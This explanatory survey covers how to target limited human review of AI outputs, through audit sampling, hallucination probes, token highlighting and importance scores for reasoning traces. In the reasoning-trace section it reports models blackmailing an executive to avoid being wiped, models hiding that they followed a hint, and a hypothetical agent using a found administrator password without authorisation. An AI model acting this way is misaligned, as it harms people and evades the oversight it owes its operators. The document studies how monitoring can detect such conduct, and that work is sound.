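Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this by estimating how often GPT-4 answered people's questions better than Claude 2.1. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, the method needed about 40% of the budget that strong ratings alone would have required. But the strong rater was the majority verdict of ten runs of another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the weak rater was a small model trained to imitate those verdicts. The settings also came from earlier comparisons of other models. The improvement was smaller when the researchers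 had to estimate the settings from 200 fully labelled items. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing items by expected disagreement was barely better than sending a fixed share to the strong rater, because the weak rater's uncertainty estimates hardly varied.

### When reviewers see only flagged items

All of these methods need human labels from every part of the output, but a system built to catch errors doesn't produce them. If reviewers read all 1,000 high-risk outputs in the opening example and nothing else, they find 300 errors. Those are 77% of all errors if 1% of the low-risk group is wrong and 25% if 10% is wrong, but the reviewers' records are the same in both cases.

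Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to medicine, where researchers have long known that a test's measured accuracy can be biased if only selected patients get the definitive examination. Adding more reviews selected the same way doesn't correct the bias. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that, without further assumptions, selectively labeled data cannot determine even a model's average error.

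In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show that a moderation filter can be highly accurate and still miss most toxic comments. The Act, an EU law, requires online platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. They ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million news-site comments that already had human labels, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but a filter that removed nothing would have been about 94% accurate. Of the comments it removed, 58% were toxic, which a platform could find out by checking only the removed comments. But the filter removed only 33% of all toxic comments, and calculating that figure requires reading comments it left up.

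Retraining can make the gap permanent. Suppose a detector of harmful code never flags code in one rare programming language. Reviewers never see that code, so the labelled data contain no examples of it, and the next detector must extrapolate from other languages. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that when human decision-makers always sort some cases the same way, a model trained on the observed outcomes extrapolates to cases without them, not necessarily correctly. If the developers also treat unreviewed outputs as harmless, they train the new detector to repeat the old one's misses. A test set drawn from reviewed items has the same gap, so the new detector's score won't reveal the problem.

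### The random audit sample

The remedy is to give every output some chance of review and to record that chance when selecting outputs. Inverse-probability weighting then counts each error found as 1 divided by the output's chance of review. In the table's second plan, reviewers read a random 400 of the 1,000 high-risk outputs and a random 100 of the 9,000 low-risk ones. Each high-risk output has a 40% chance of review, so an error there counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 errors. Each low-risk output has a 1-in-90 chance, so an error there counts as 90. On average, reviewers find 120 errors in the first group and 1 in the second, so the estimated total averages 120 × 2.5 + 1 × 90 = 390, the true number. Gibbs and colleagues' auditing method, described earlier, relies on a similar random check of decisions that score as safe.

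Each output's chance of being reviewed must be known and above zero. If reviewers took the 400 highest-scoring outputs instead of a random 400, the other 600 high-risk outputs would have no chance of review, and no weighting could make the sample represent them. Outputs that reviewers pick on a hunch can't be weighted either, because their chance of being picked is unknown.

Moving 100 reviews to the low-risk group catches 29 fewer errors and gives only a rough estimate of how many errors that group contains. There is a 37% chance that the 100 reviewed low-risk outputs contain no errors, which would make the estimate zero. Finding one error would make it 90, and finding two would make it 180.

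The number of reviews needed rises steeply as errors become rarer. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs are wrong, an operator needs about 3,000 random reviews with no errors found. If reviewers notice only half of errors, the operator needs about 6,000. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of calculation for records of AI agents at work. Ruling out a flaw rate of 5% or more takes about 75 records with no flaws found if people notice 80% of flaws, and about 120 if an automated scanner detects 50%.

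Measuring a rare error rate takes far more labels than setting an upper limit on it. Wei and colleagues aimed for an estimate within 20% of the true rate, with 95% confidence. By the standard formula, this takes about 2,200 random labels when 4.1% of unremoved comments are toxic, as in their data, and about 96,000 when the rate is 1 in 1,000. They reduced the number of labels by up to half by sorting comments into bands with a trained classifier, labelling a few from each band, and then dividing the remaining labels among the bands by Neyman allocation. They added one imaginary toxic comment and one harmless one to each band's count so that a band would still get more labels if its first ones were all harmless. A poor classifier would make this method less efficient but wouldn't bias the estimate, because people still supply the labels.

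Sampling by score helps only to the extent that the score separates missed errors from harmless outputs. Errors that the detector misses completely may be scattered through the lowest band, and the only way to measure them is to read many randomly chosen outputs. Sampling that band very thinly is risky because a single sampled error with a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection adds 1,000 errors to the estimate. The rarity of missed errors also limits retraining, since even the 331 low-risk reviews under Neyman allocation would yield only about three examples.

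Mohl and colleagues used this kind of sampling to test their scanners. They aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records for each benchmark, then weighted the results. A scanner based on GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 70% of cases of one flaw, in which the AI agent could find the answer without doing the task (95% interval 58 to 84%). It caught an estimated 74% of cases of broken tools, but the interval was 42 to 100% because the sample contained so few real cases.

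The people checking these records could also see the scanner's verdict, which may have influenced theirs. Weighting corrects for which items reviewers read, but not for errors they miss. If the reviewers in the opening example noticed only half the errors, even a perfectly designed sample would give an estimated error rate of about 2% instead of 3.9%.

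## Highlighting the words of an output that most need checking

A reviewer checking a long answer or program still has to decide where to look. Some interfaces help by shading the words with the highest risk scores, much as a spell checker underlines misspellings. The unit of review is then a token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at each step, and the review budget is the reader's time and attention. Unlike a reviewer who works through a queue, the reader can also see the unmarked words, so highlights can only shift attention.

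Language models already compute one such score. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an interface can highlight the output tokens that had a low probability. OpenAI's developer website once offered this as an option. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this highlighting helps programmers correct code.

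### An experiment with thirty programmers

The thirty programmers, all employees of a large US technology company, each corrected errors in three short Python programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022. They had up to ten minutes per program and could run tests on their code at any time. Current coding models would seldom make such basic mistakes, so the study is mainly useful as evidence about human reviewers.

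Every programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on improbable tokens, and once with highlights on tokens that other programmers had edited. To find the edited tokens, the researchers had asked nine other people to repair the same programs, with six people working on each program. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed or removed, and called this the edit model. They set the probability threshold at 0.694 so that both methods marked about the same amount of text (205 characters for improbable tokens and 203 for the edit model).

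| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time, capped at 10 minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Programmers who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that survived unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Survival of the same tokens when nobody highlighted them | – | 76.8% | 53.5% |
| Rating of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

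Highlighting improbable tokens had no measurable benefit. Programmers finished about a minute sooner with the edit model's highlights than with highlights on improbable tokens, a statistically significant difference. They finished 40 seconds sooner than with no highlights, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hides part of the effect, because on two of the three programs everyone who finished in time passed all the tests.

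The survival figures are more informative. Programmers changed most of the tokens that the edit model highlighted but only about a quarter of the highlighted improbable ones. Part of this gap exists because the edit model picks tokens that people would change anyway, so the table also gives the survival of the same tokens without highlights. By that comparison, highlighting lowered survival by 18 percentage points for the edit model's tokens and by 3 points for improbable ones. The programmers evidently acted on a highlight when the marked token looked worth changing, rather than editing whatever was shaded.

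### Why improbable words are often correct

A low probability means that the model could easily have written something else, and in many places something else would have been equally good. For example, "count", "total" and "n" may all be suitable names for a new variable. If the model divides its probability evenly among them, each gets about 0.33, well below the threshold of 0.694, so the interface marks whichever name the model picks. The same happens at the start of a new block of code, where the program could continue in several ways.

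One exercise was to convert a number to base 7. The only error the tests could detect was an extra "0" that the program added to every result. The probability method left the "0" unmarked but highlighted correct words such as "class", "if", "else" and "return". In another program, it highlighted a comment that contained only the word "Solution".

The probability method also missed errors that the model had written with high probability. The third program was supposed to be in Python but looks like Ruby, which closes blocks of code with "end". Python doesn't allow this. Once the model had started writing Ruby, "end" was probably the most likely next word, which would explain why the method didn't mark it. The method also missed the lower-case "true" and "false", which Python capitalizes, and a function name that differed from the one in the instructions. The edit model highlighted all of these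 errors.

The probability method was sometimes right. In a program for finding the most common word in a text, it and the edit model both marked a misused function. But when only one highlight in several is useful, readers may stop looking at them. One programmer remembered a highlight on every second or third line and said he had ignored them all as noise.

### How close the edit model comes to an ideal signal

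The edit model was built from people's corrections to the same programs that the thirty participants then received. No working product could have that advantage, so the model's results show what a nearly ideal signal could do. To highlight new code, a company would have to train a model on records of how its users edit AI suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that makers of coding assistants already collect such data. The study did not test whether such a model would be accurate enough to help.

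Even good records of edits would be an imperfect guide to errors. People change working code for reasons of style, so a model trained on their edits would highlight some code that works. People also overlook errors, and the model would leave similar errors unmarked, which is the selective labels problem again.

Highlights also cannot mark code that is missing. Removing the extra "0" from the base 7 program was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in one special case because it lacked the lines to handle it. Three of the nine programmers who had the edit model's highlights on this program submitted it with that fault, compared with two of the eleven who had no highlights. Those three submitted after 6.8 minutes on average, and the other two after 7.5 minutes. These numbers are far too small to show that the highlights made anyone careless.

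Several participants said that they took an unmarked passage to be correct, but a rough check of the study's figures shows no sign that programmers edited unmarked code less as a result. With the edit model's highlights, they kept 87.1% of the unmarked tokens. The averages in the table imply that programmers also kept about 87% of those tokens when they saw no highlights. However, most of the unmarked code was correct, so there was little for them to find.

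### Checking whether repeated answers agree

For text, researchers have tried to separate uncertainty about facts from variation in wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that asks a model the same question several times and compares what the answers mean. The answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all mean the same thing. But when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, so its answers differed in meaning.

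The method has three steps. The model first produces several answers, ten in the main experiments. A second program then groups answers that imply each other, so that each group has one meaning. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread among them:

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here *p_k* is the share of answers in group *k*. This is the simplest version, and another weights the answers by their probabilities. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If six mean one thing, three another and one something else, it is 0.90. If all ten differ in meaning, it reaches its maximum of 2.30.

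Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the probabilities of the exact wording. But the step that groups answers by meaning can make mistakes. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the program counted these as different meanings, which made the answer look doubtful.

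Most of these answers were one sentence long. To apply the method to a paragraph, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split the text into single claims and write questions for each claim to answer. The original model then answered each question three more times. A claim got a high score if the new answers disagreed with one another or with the claim. In a test on 150 claims from short biographies by GPT-4, this score ranked false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true.

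The procedure needs a lot of computation. For a paragraph with ten claims and two questions per claim, the model has to write 60 new answers, and another program has to compare up to 120 pairs. The number of comparisons per question grows with the square of the number of answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that reaches the same accuracy with 41% fewer answers on average, but even this method is slow for an interface that shades words as the model writes them.

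Repetition also can't reveal an error the model makes every time, like the confidently wrong answers Wang found. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to errors that vary at random from one answer to the next.

### Probes that mark invented names, dates and citations

A probe on the model's activations can score every token while the model writes, with almost no added computation. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such probes to detect invented entities, which are mostly names, dates, places and citations. They chose entities over whole claims because an entity has clear boundaries and a program can score it as soon as it appears.

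For the training examples, the researchers asked models for detailed answers on history, medicine, law and other subjects. A stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as invented.

The probe gives each token a probability of belonging to an invented entity. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may be in just one of them, such as the final digits of "born in 2002". This rule suits a short name better than a long conversation, where a single stray token could determine the result. Obeso and colleagues also tested a stronger version, the LoRA probe, which adds small trainable parts to the language model and can therefore change what the model writes.

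The table gives results for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The "found" columns show the share of invented entities that each score marks when it also marks 10% of the real ones.

| Score | AUROC, general answers | Found | AUROC, medical answers | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbability of the token | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
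| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

The probes' performance on the medical questions is encouraging because their training did not include them. The table may understate semantic entropy's performance, because the researchers used their own adaptation of it for long text. On short answers, Farquhar and colleagues had found the opposite order, with a classifier trained on activations scoring only 0.687, well below semantic entropy. On short trivia questions in the newer study, the order depended on the model. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, next-token entropy (0.94) slightly outperformed the simple probe (0.92). Probes have the clearest advantage in long answers, where the next word is uncertain just because the model could say many true things next.

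Even with the best probe, a reader would have a lot to check. Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, 20 of them invented. At the setting in the table, the LoRA probe would mark about 14 of the invented entities and 8 real ones, and miss the other 6 invented ones. If only 5 of the 100 were invented, it would mark 3 or 4 of them and 9 or 10 real ones, so nearly three in four marks would be false alarms.

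All these scores measure agreement with Claude's labels, which contain errors. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if one entity in ten were invented, the process would label about 22% as invented, and nearly two thirds of those labels would be wrong. The true share of invented entities in the training text was probably higher than one in ten, because the researchers wrote prompts that encourage invention. In a separate check of 50 entities, a person agreed with 84% of the labels.

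Probes transferred well between models. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of five models and used it to check text by the other four. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the figure for a model checking its own text. A developer could therefore use one model to check another's output, though this would require running the second model. Obeso and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the probes detect general signs of factual error. It also implies that the probes need little information that only the writing model has, and some of what they detect could be surface features of the text. Probes trained on short answers transferred less well, scoring about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

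A follow-up, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), reports that small neural networks detect invented entities better than simple probes do. But many false statements, such as "Marie Curie was born in Paris", connect real entities incorrectly. A probe for entities will not catch these errors reliably, although the labelling process sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases. People also find it hard to say where an error starts and ends. In *U-Lens* (2026), a study of people reading long AI answers, participants hesitated over how much text to mark as uncertain.

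Obeso and colleagues also tried using the probe to stop an answer automatically and have the model reply that it didn't know whenever any token's score passed a threshold. Reducing false answers meaningfully this way also removed about half of the correct ones. A false alarm does less damage when the probe only highlights words, because the reader can look at the word and move on.

### What readers do with the marks

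These detection scores don't measure whether people find more errors with highlights. The most direct evidence comes from translation. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar et al., 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Each language had four groups of three translators. One group saw no highlights, and the other three each saw a different kind. The first kind marked words that other translators had changed, an approach similar to the edit model for code. The second came from a program trained on human error labels, and the third from the translation model's own uncertainty.

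The researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the text, such as a wrong number or a missing "no". Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them, while those with highlights corrected 60 to 63%, depending on the kind of highlight. But most of the translators said in a questionnaire that highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The highlights also didn't make them consistently faster.

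Correction rates were almost the same however many of the errors a method marked. Highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 errors in both languages, while the other kinds covered fewer than two thirds. The uncertainty highlights probably covered every error because the researchers had planted words that the translation model would not have chosen. A model can assign much higher probability to its own mistakes, as the Codex programs show. Translators also left some highlighted errors uncorrected. One planted error turned "no significant differences" into "significant differences". Three of six translators fixed it without highlights, but only two of six did so when the uncertainty method had marked it.

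It is harder to tell whether highlighting makes people miss more of the errors it leaves unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for scoring the uncertainty of single phrases, warns that readers may assume the unmarked parts of an answer have been checked. This would do the most harm when the model repeats the same false claim every time. The warning is plausible, but *SpanUQ* includes no measurements of readers to support it.

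Sarti and colleagues' results on planted errors include only four cases where a highlighting method left an error unmarked in both languages. In three, translators with highlights corrected the error more often than those without, perhaps because a nearby highlight drew their attention to the right sentence. In the fourth, the error was added text, which all six translators without highlights removed but only three of the six with highlights did.

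There is more data on ordinary edits, and the results differ by language. One kind of highlight was based on other translators' edits. In the social media texts, Dutch translators who saw these highlights changed 7% of the unmarked text, while those who worked without highlights changed 15% of the same text. Dutch translators also changed less of the unmarked text with the other two kinds of highlight, and in medical texts. Italian translators changed more of the unmarked text with highlights in every comparison, for example 13% instead of 4%. Each group had three translators, so these may be differences between individuals. An edit also may not correct an error, so fewer edits could mean fewer unnecessary changes.

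Settling the question would take a much larger experiment. If readers catch 44% of errors without highlights, it would take about 370 attempts per condition to show with reasonable confidence that they catch only 34% of unmarked errors when other words are highlighted. The four cases above include only 24 attempts with highlights.

When people use an AI's answer as advice, highlights may simply make them more suspicious of all of it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people hard logic questions and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered before and after reading advice from GPT-4o, which was often wrong by design. Some saw the advice with its improbable words shaded. On the logic questions, these participants followed wrong advice less often than those who saw plain text, but they also seemed to follow correct advice less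 often, and their final answers were no more accurate. They also rated the advice less favourably. Only a fixed sentence at the end of the advice, reminding people to verify it, significantly improved their choice of when to follow the advice, and it did so only on the logic questions.

Marking the wrong figure itself seems to work better. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an AI search tool reported a very small luggage space for a large car. People were more likely to ask a follow-up question when the interface coloured this number as uncertain.

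Highlights that show support for an answer can make people less likely to catch its errors. In *HoT* (2025), the highlights linked steps of an AI's answer to facts in the question. People checked the answers faster but also became more likely to accept them, which helps only when the answer is right. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023) found that highlighting supporting facts in background material barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers, with a rate of 0.46 with the highlights and 0.47 without them.

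## Choosing which steps of a model's reasoning to read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, is often much longer than the answer, so a reviewer may have time to read only a few sentences of it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) score each sentence by its effect on the final answer. They developed the score to study how models reason, but a reviewer could also use it to decide what to read. The score doesn't estimate how likely a sentence is to be wrong.

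Scoring one sentence takes four steps:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times. Each continuation starts with a replacement sentence and runs to a final answer.
2. Discard the continuations whose replacement means much the same as the original. A small language model measures how similar the two sentences are, and the researchers set the cut-off at the median similarity in their data.
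3. Cut the trace just after the sentence and generate 100 continuations that keep it.
4. Compare how often each final answer occurs with and without the sentence.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$\text{importance} = \sum_{a} p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

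Here *a* runs over the possible final answers. In an invented example, 90 of the 100 continuations that keep a sentence answer "19" and 10 answer "20". Of the 100 that start before the sentence, 40 restate it, so step 2 discards them. Of the remaining 60, 24 answer "19" and 36 answer "20". Removing the sentence lowers the chance of "19" from 0.9 to 0.4, so its importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75. If step 2 had kept the 40 restatements and 36 of them had answered "19", the chance of "19" without the sentence would have been 0.6 and the importance 0.31.

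### Plans and second thoughts scored highest

Bogdan and colleagues tested the method on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten competition-style mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had the highest average importance. Recalled facts scored lower, as did calculations, which made up a third of all sentences. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern on the same ten problems. The sample is small, and the researchers picked problems on which the answer could easily have gone either way.

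In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It counted five digits, multiplied by four and got 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the first of those 20 digits is a zero. Five sentences after the mistake, the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which led it to the right answer. That proposal had the highest importance in the trace. A reviewer who read only the top-ranked sentence would have seen the model switch methods but not the error.

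The researchers also tried two measures based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. The first records how strongly later sentences draw on a given sentence through "receiver heads", components that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The second blocks all attention to a sentence and measures how the model's predictions for later text change. Both measures agreed weakly but consistently with the resampling results. Their rank correlations were 0.22 and 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and each was positive in at least 18 of the 20 traces. Both comparisons used a sentence's effect on later sentences, so they don't show that attention predicts the sentence's effect on the final answer.

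### When the model supplies the missing step later

A sentence can score near zero even though the answer depends on what it says. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is working out a price before tax, and an early sentence says that the quoted total includes tax. With that sentence, the model is right 90% of the time. The researchers then collect 100 continuations that start with something else. The model still mentions the tax later in 96 of them, and 86 of those are right. It never mentions the tax in the other 4, and only 1 of those is right. The chance of a right answer without the sentence is therefore 87%, so the sentence's importance is just 0.005. If the researchers used only the four continuations that never mention the tax, the chance would be 25% and the importance 1.19, but four runs are too few to trust.

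Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, get around this by resampling repeatedly. Whenever the idea reappears, they cut the trace at the sentence that reintroduced it and have the model continue again, until the idea no longer comes up. They compute importance only from continuations in which it never reappears. This needs even more runs than the original method.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a related measure: how much adding a step changes the chance of the final answer. They point out that a strong model evaluating a logical expression may reach the right answer from any point in its trace. A step that works out part of the expression then has zero measured effect, even though the answer logically requires it. Du and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, since the step didn't change what the model was going to answer.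 But a reviewer checking whether the argument is sound would still have to read the step.

### Ranking the sentences can cost more than reading them

Scoring a trace of 100 sentences with 100 continuations each takes about 10,000 runs rather than 20,000, because the runs that keep one sentence also serve as the runs that replace the next. The traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 4,208 tokens. If continuations average half the length of the trace, scoring all 144 sentences in a trace of that length takes about 14,400 runs and 30 million tokens, roughly 7,000 times the length of the trace. That would cost $30 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. A person could read the whole trace, roughly 3,000 words, in about 15 minutes, which would cost $15 at $60 an hour.

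Even 100 continuations per sentence give only a rough estimate of the chance of an answer. Du and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a change of 0.1 in that chance can take about 392 continuations at each cut, or 39,200 for a trace of 100 sentences. They generated 50 per cut and pooled neighbouring cuts to find points where the chance moved to a new level and stayed there. In traces by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, they could establish a change of more than 0.1 for only about 2% of steps. A reviewer would have very little to read if a method that needs less computation could find those steps.

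A shortcut is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. The runs are much shorter, but this method gives a plan no credit if the model hasn't yet done the calculation the plan calls for. In the binary-digits problem, it missed the sentence that redirected the model towards the right answer. The receiver-head score takes even less compute because it needs no extra runs, but it requires access to the model's internals, and a sentence's position in the trace affects its score.

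If the answer is known to be wrong, a binary search can find the first error with far fewer runs, as *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes. The search cuts the trace in the middle and runs continuations from there. If at least one reaches the correct answer, the first error should be in the second half, and otherwise it should be in the first. Repeating this on the chosen half locates the error among 100 steps with about seven cuts, or 700 runs at 100 per cut. The method requires knowing the correct answer, so it is better suited to producing training data than to reviewing new outputs. It also goes wrong if the model can recover from a mistake, because the search then moves to the wrong half. *SCAN* (2025) reports that labels made from continuations often misjudge steps, mainly because of the limits of the model that writes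 the continuations.

Another option is to have a language model read the trace and pick out the important steps, but this works badly. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, call a step important if removing it stops the model from reaching the right answer. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rank the steps in traces by five other models, then deleted as many steps as they could, lowest-ranked first, while the model still reached the right answer. This left more steps than deleting in random order, for all five models on two sets of mathematics problems. When Gemini classified single steps as removable or not, it was right at most 60% of the time.

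A probe on the activations of the model that wrote the trace was right at least 80% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would score 50%. It could also classify a step before the model had written the next one. But Nikankin and colleagues used only traces with correct answers, and they left out many steps that their gradient-based labelling method could not clearly put in either group. Accuracy across all steps of an ordinary trace would probably be lower.

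Du and colleagues trained language models, called critics, to predict from the text which steps change the answer. The critics are quick to run, but training them requires measuring the effects of steps directly, which takes a lot of compute. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest in traces that ended in a wrong answer, 55 to 60% did change the answer. In traces that ended in a right answer, only 8 to 16% did, compared with about 2% of steps chosen at random. A reviewer with time for 50 steps out of 10,000 would therefore find about 29 that change the answer if all the answers were wrong and about 6 if all were right. In practice, the reviewer seldom knows which answers are wrong. The critics may also have benefited from an easy clue, because the step that changes the answer in a wrong trace is often the one that states it.

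### Influential sentences and dangerous ones

A sentence can reveal something dangerous without affecting the answer. For example, a coding agent that is fixing a bug might write in its trace that it will use an administrator password it has found to read private logs. It would have fixed the bug in the same way without the logs, so the sentence has no influence on the fix. But nobody had authorised the agent to use the password, and this is what a reviewer most needs to know. The sentence would score highly if the measured outcome were whether the agent uses the password, though an operator would have to think of that outcome beforehand.

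In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues gave four models the role of an office email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant's system that afternoon. They analysed 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail. Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003, even after the researchers had removed the idea from the rest of the trace. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail scored higher.

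The researchers take this as tentative evidence that self-preservation did not drive the blackmail, which would be useful to know in an investigation. But a reviewer reading the steps in order of importance would reach the statements about survival last, even though they are among the clearest warnings in the trace.

Influence can also be spread across so many sentences that none stands out. Macar and colleagues collected 40 traces in which a model followed a hint towards a wrong answer without mentioning it. They pasted longer and longer openings of each trace into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times from each. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the change. Du and colleagues also found few influential steps when a prompt steered the model's answer. They asked a model to judge 100 personal conflicts,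 and at least one step was consequential in 58% of its responses, but in only 15% when the prompt suggested a verdict. The suggestion had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began, so importance scores gave a reviewer almost no help in choosing which steps to read.

Errors raise the same difficulty. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which people marked the incorrect steps. Some solutions reach the correct answer despite an error, and this is more common on harder problems. An error that didn't change the answer may well have a low importance score, but a student or engineer who reuses that step would want to know about it.

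*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) separates whether a step is valid from how it affects the model's chance of reaching a right answer. For each point in a failed trace, it takes the highest chance of a right answer at that point or any later one. It places the failure where this figure drops below a threshold, because the chance stays below the threshold from then on. In one example, the method picks out the step that introduced a sign error. But it would not flag an error that the model later corrected, like the count of 20 in the binary-digits trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) instead has people label errors in traces sentence by sentence, including those the model corrected.

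Few studies appear to have tested importance scores directly against such human labels. Du et al. and Nikankin et al. both tested whether a method that uses little compute could predict a step's influence, so their accuracy figures don't measure how many errors a reviewer would find.

### Calling a human labeller partway through a trace

A program can also use the trace to decide whether a person should take over the whole item. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) does this for AI labellers that judge outputs such as generated images. The labeller might write several sentences comparing an image with the request before deciding whether they match. A program called a router, which chooses who handles each item, monitors this reasoning step by step and looks for the earliest point where human review is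 needed.

The router estimates how likely the AI and a person are to disagree on each item, and gives priority for human labelling to items where disagreement is more likely. This is close to the rule for dividing work between weak and strong raters, except that the estimate can change as the AI writes. Unlike an importance score, the estimate is meant to track how likely the label is to be wrong. The paper reports consistently better labelling accuracy than several baselines under fixed budgets of human labels.

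Calling a person early saves the computation that the rest of the AI's reasoning would have used, but it can waste a human label. A router monitoring the binary-digits trace might have called someone as soon as the model settled on 20, two sentences before it moved away from that answer. If a human label costs a dollar and a complete trace costs a cent, stopping early saves less than a cent, so one unnecessary call cancels the savings from more than a hundred others. At those prices, most of the benefit would have to come from choosing better items for people to label, which the router could do after the AI had finished.

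## Choosing which internal components to inspect

Resampling measures the importance of a written reasoning step by replacing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Researchers can do the same with parts of the network itself. The unit of review is then an internal component, such as a neuron, one of the small units that compute a model's activations. There are far too many to study one by one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, when it reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens. (They count the same neuron at two tokens as two components.)

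### Swapping one activation at a time

The exact method, activation patching, replaces one component's activation with its value from another input and measures how much the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. If nothing changes, that information is somewhere else. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including causal tracing and resample ablation.

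Kramár and colleagues swap in the other direction. They start from a prompt on which the model gives the answer of interest, and overwrite a component with its value from a reference prompt. In one test the model names the country Barcelona is in, and the reference prompt is about Beijing. They measure the effect as

$$\text{effect} = \text{loss after the swap} - \text{loss before the swap}$$

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right next word. If a swap cuts the probability of "Spain" from 90% to 45%, the effect is ln 2, or 0.69.

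*Information Flow Routes* (2024) points out that the result depends on the reference prompt. If the reference prompt were about Madrid, swapping a component that stores only the country would change nothing, because both cities are in Spain.

Activation patching is reliable for the chosen pair of prompts, but every component needs its own run. At 1,000 runs per second, patching 2.7 billion components would take a month.

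### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (\text{new activation} - \text{old activation}) \times \text{gradient}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when the activation changes slightly. If a swap would raise an activation from 2.0 to 3.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect on the loss is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. One backward pass computes the gradient for every activation, so the method takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many components there are.

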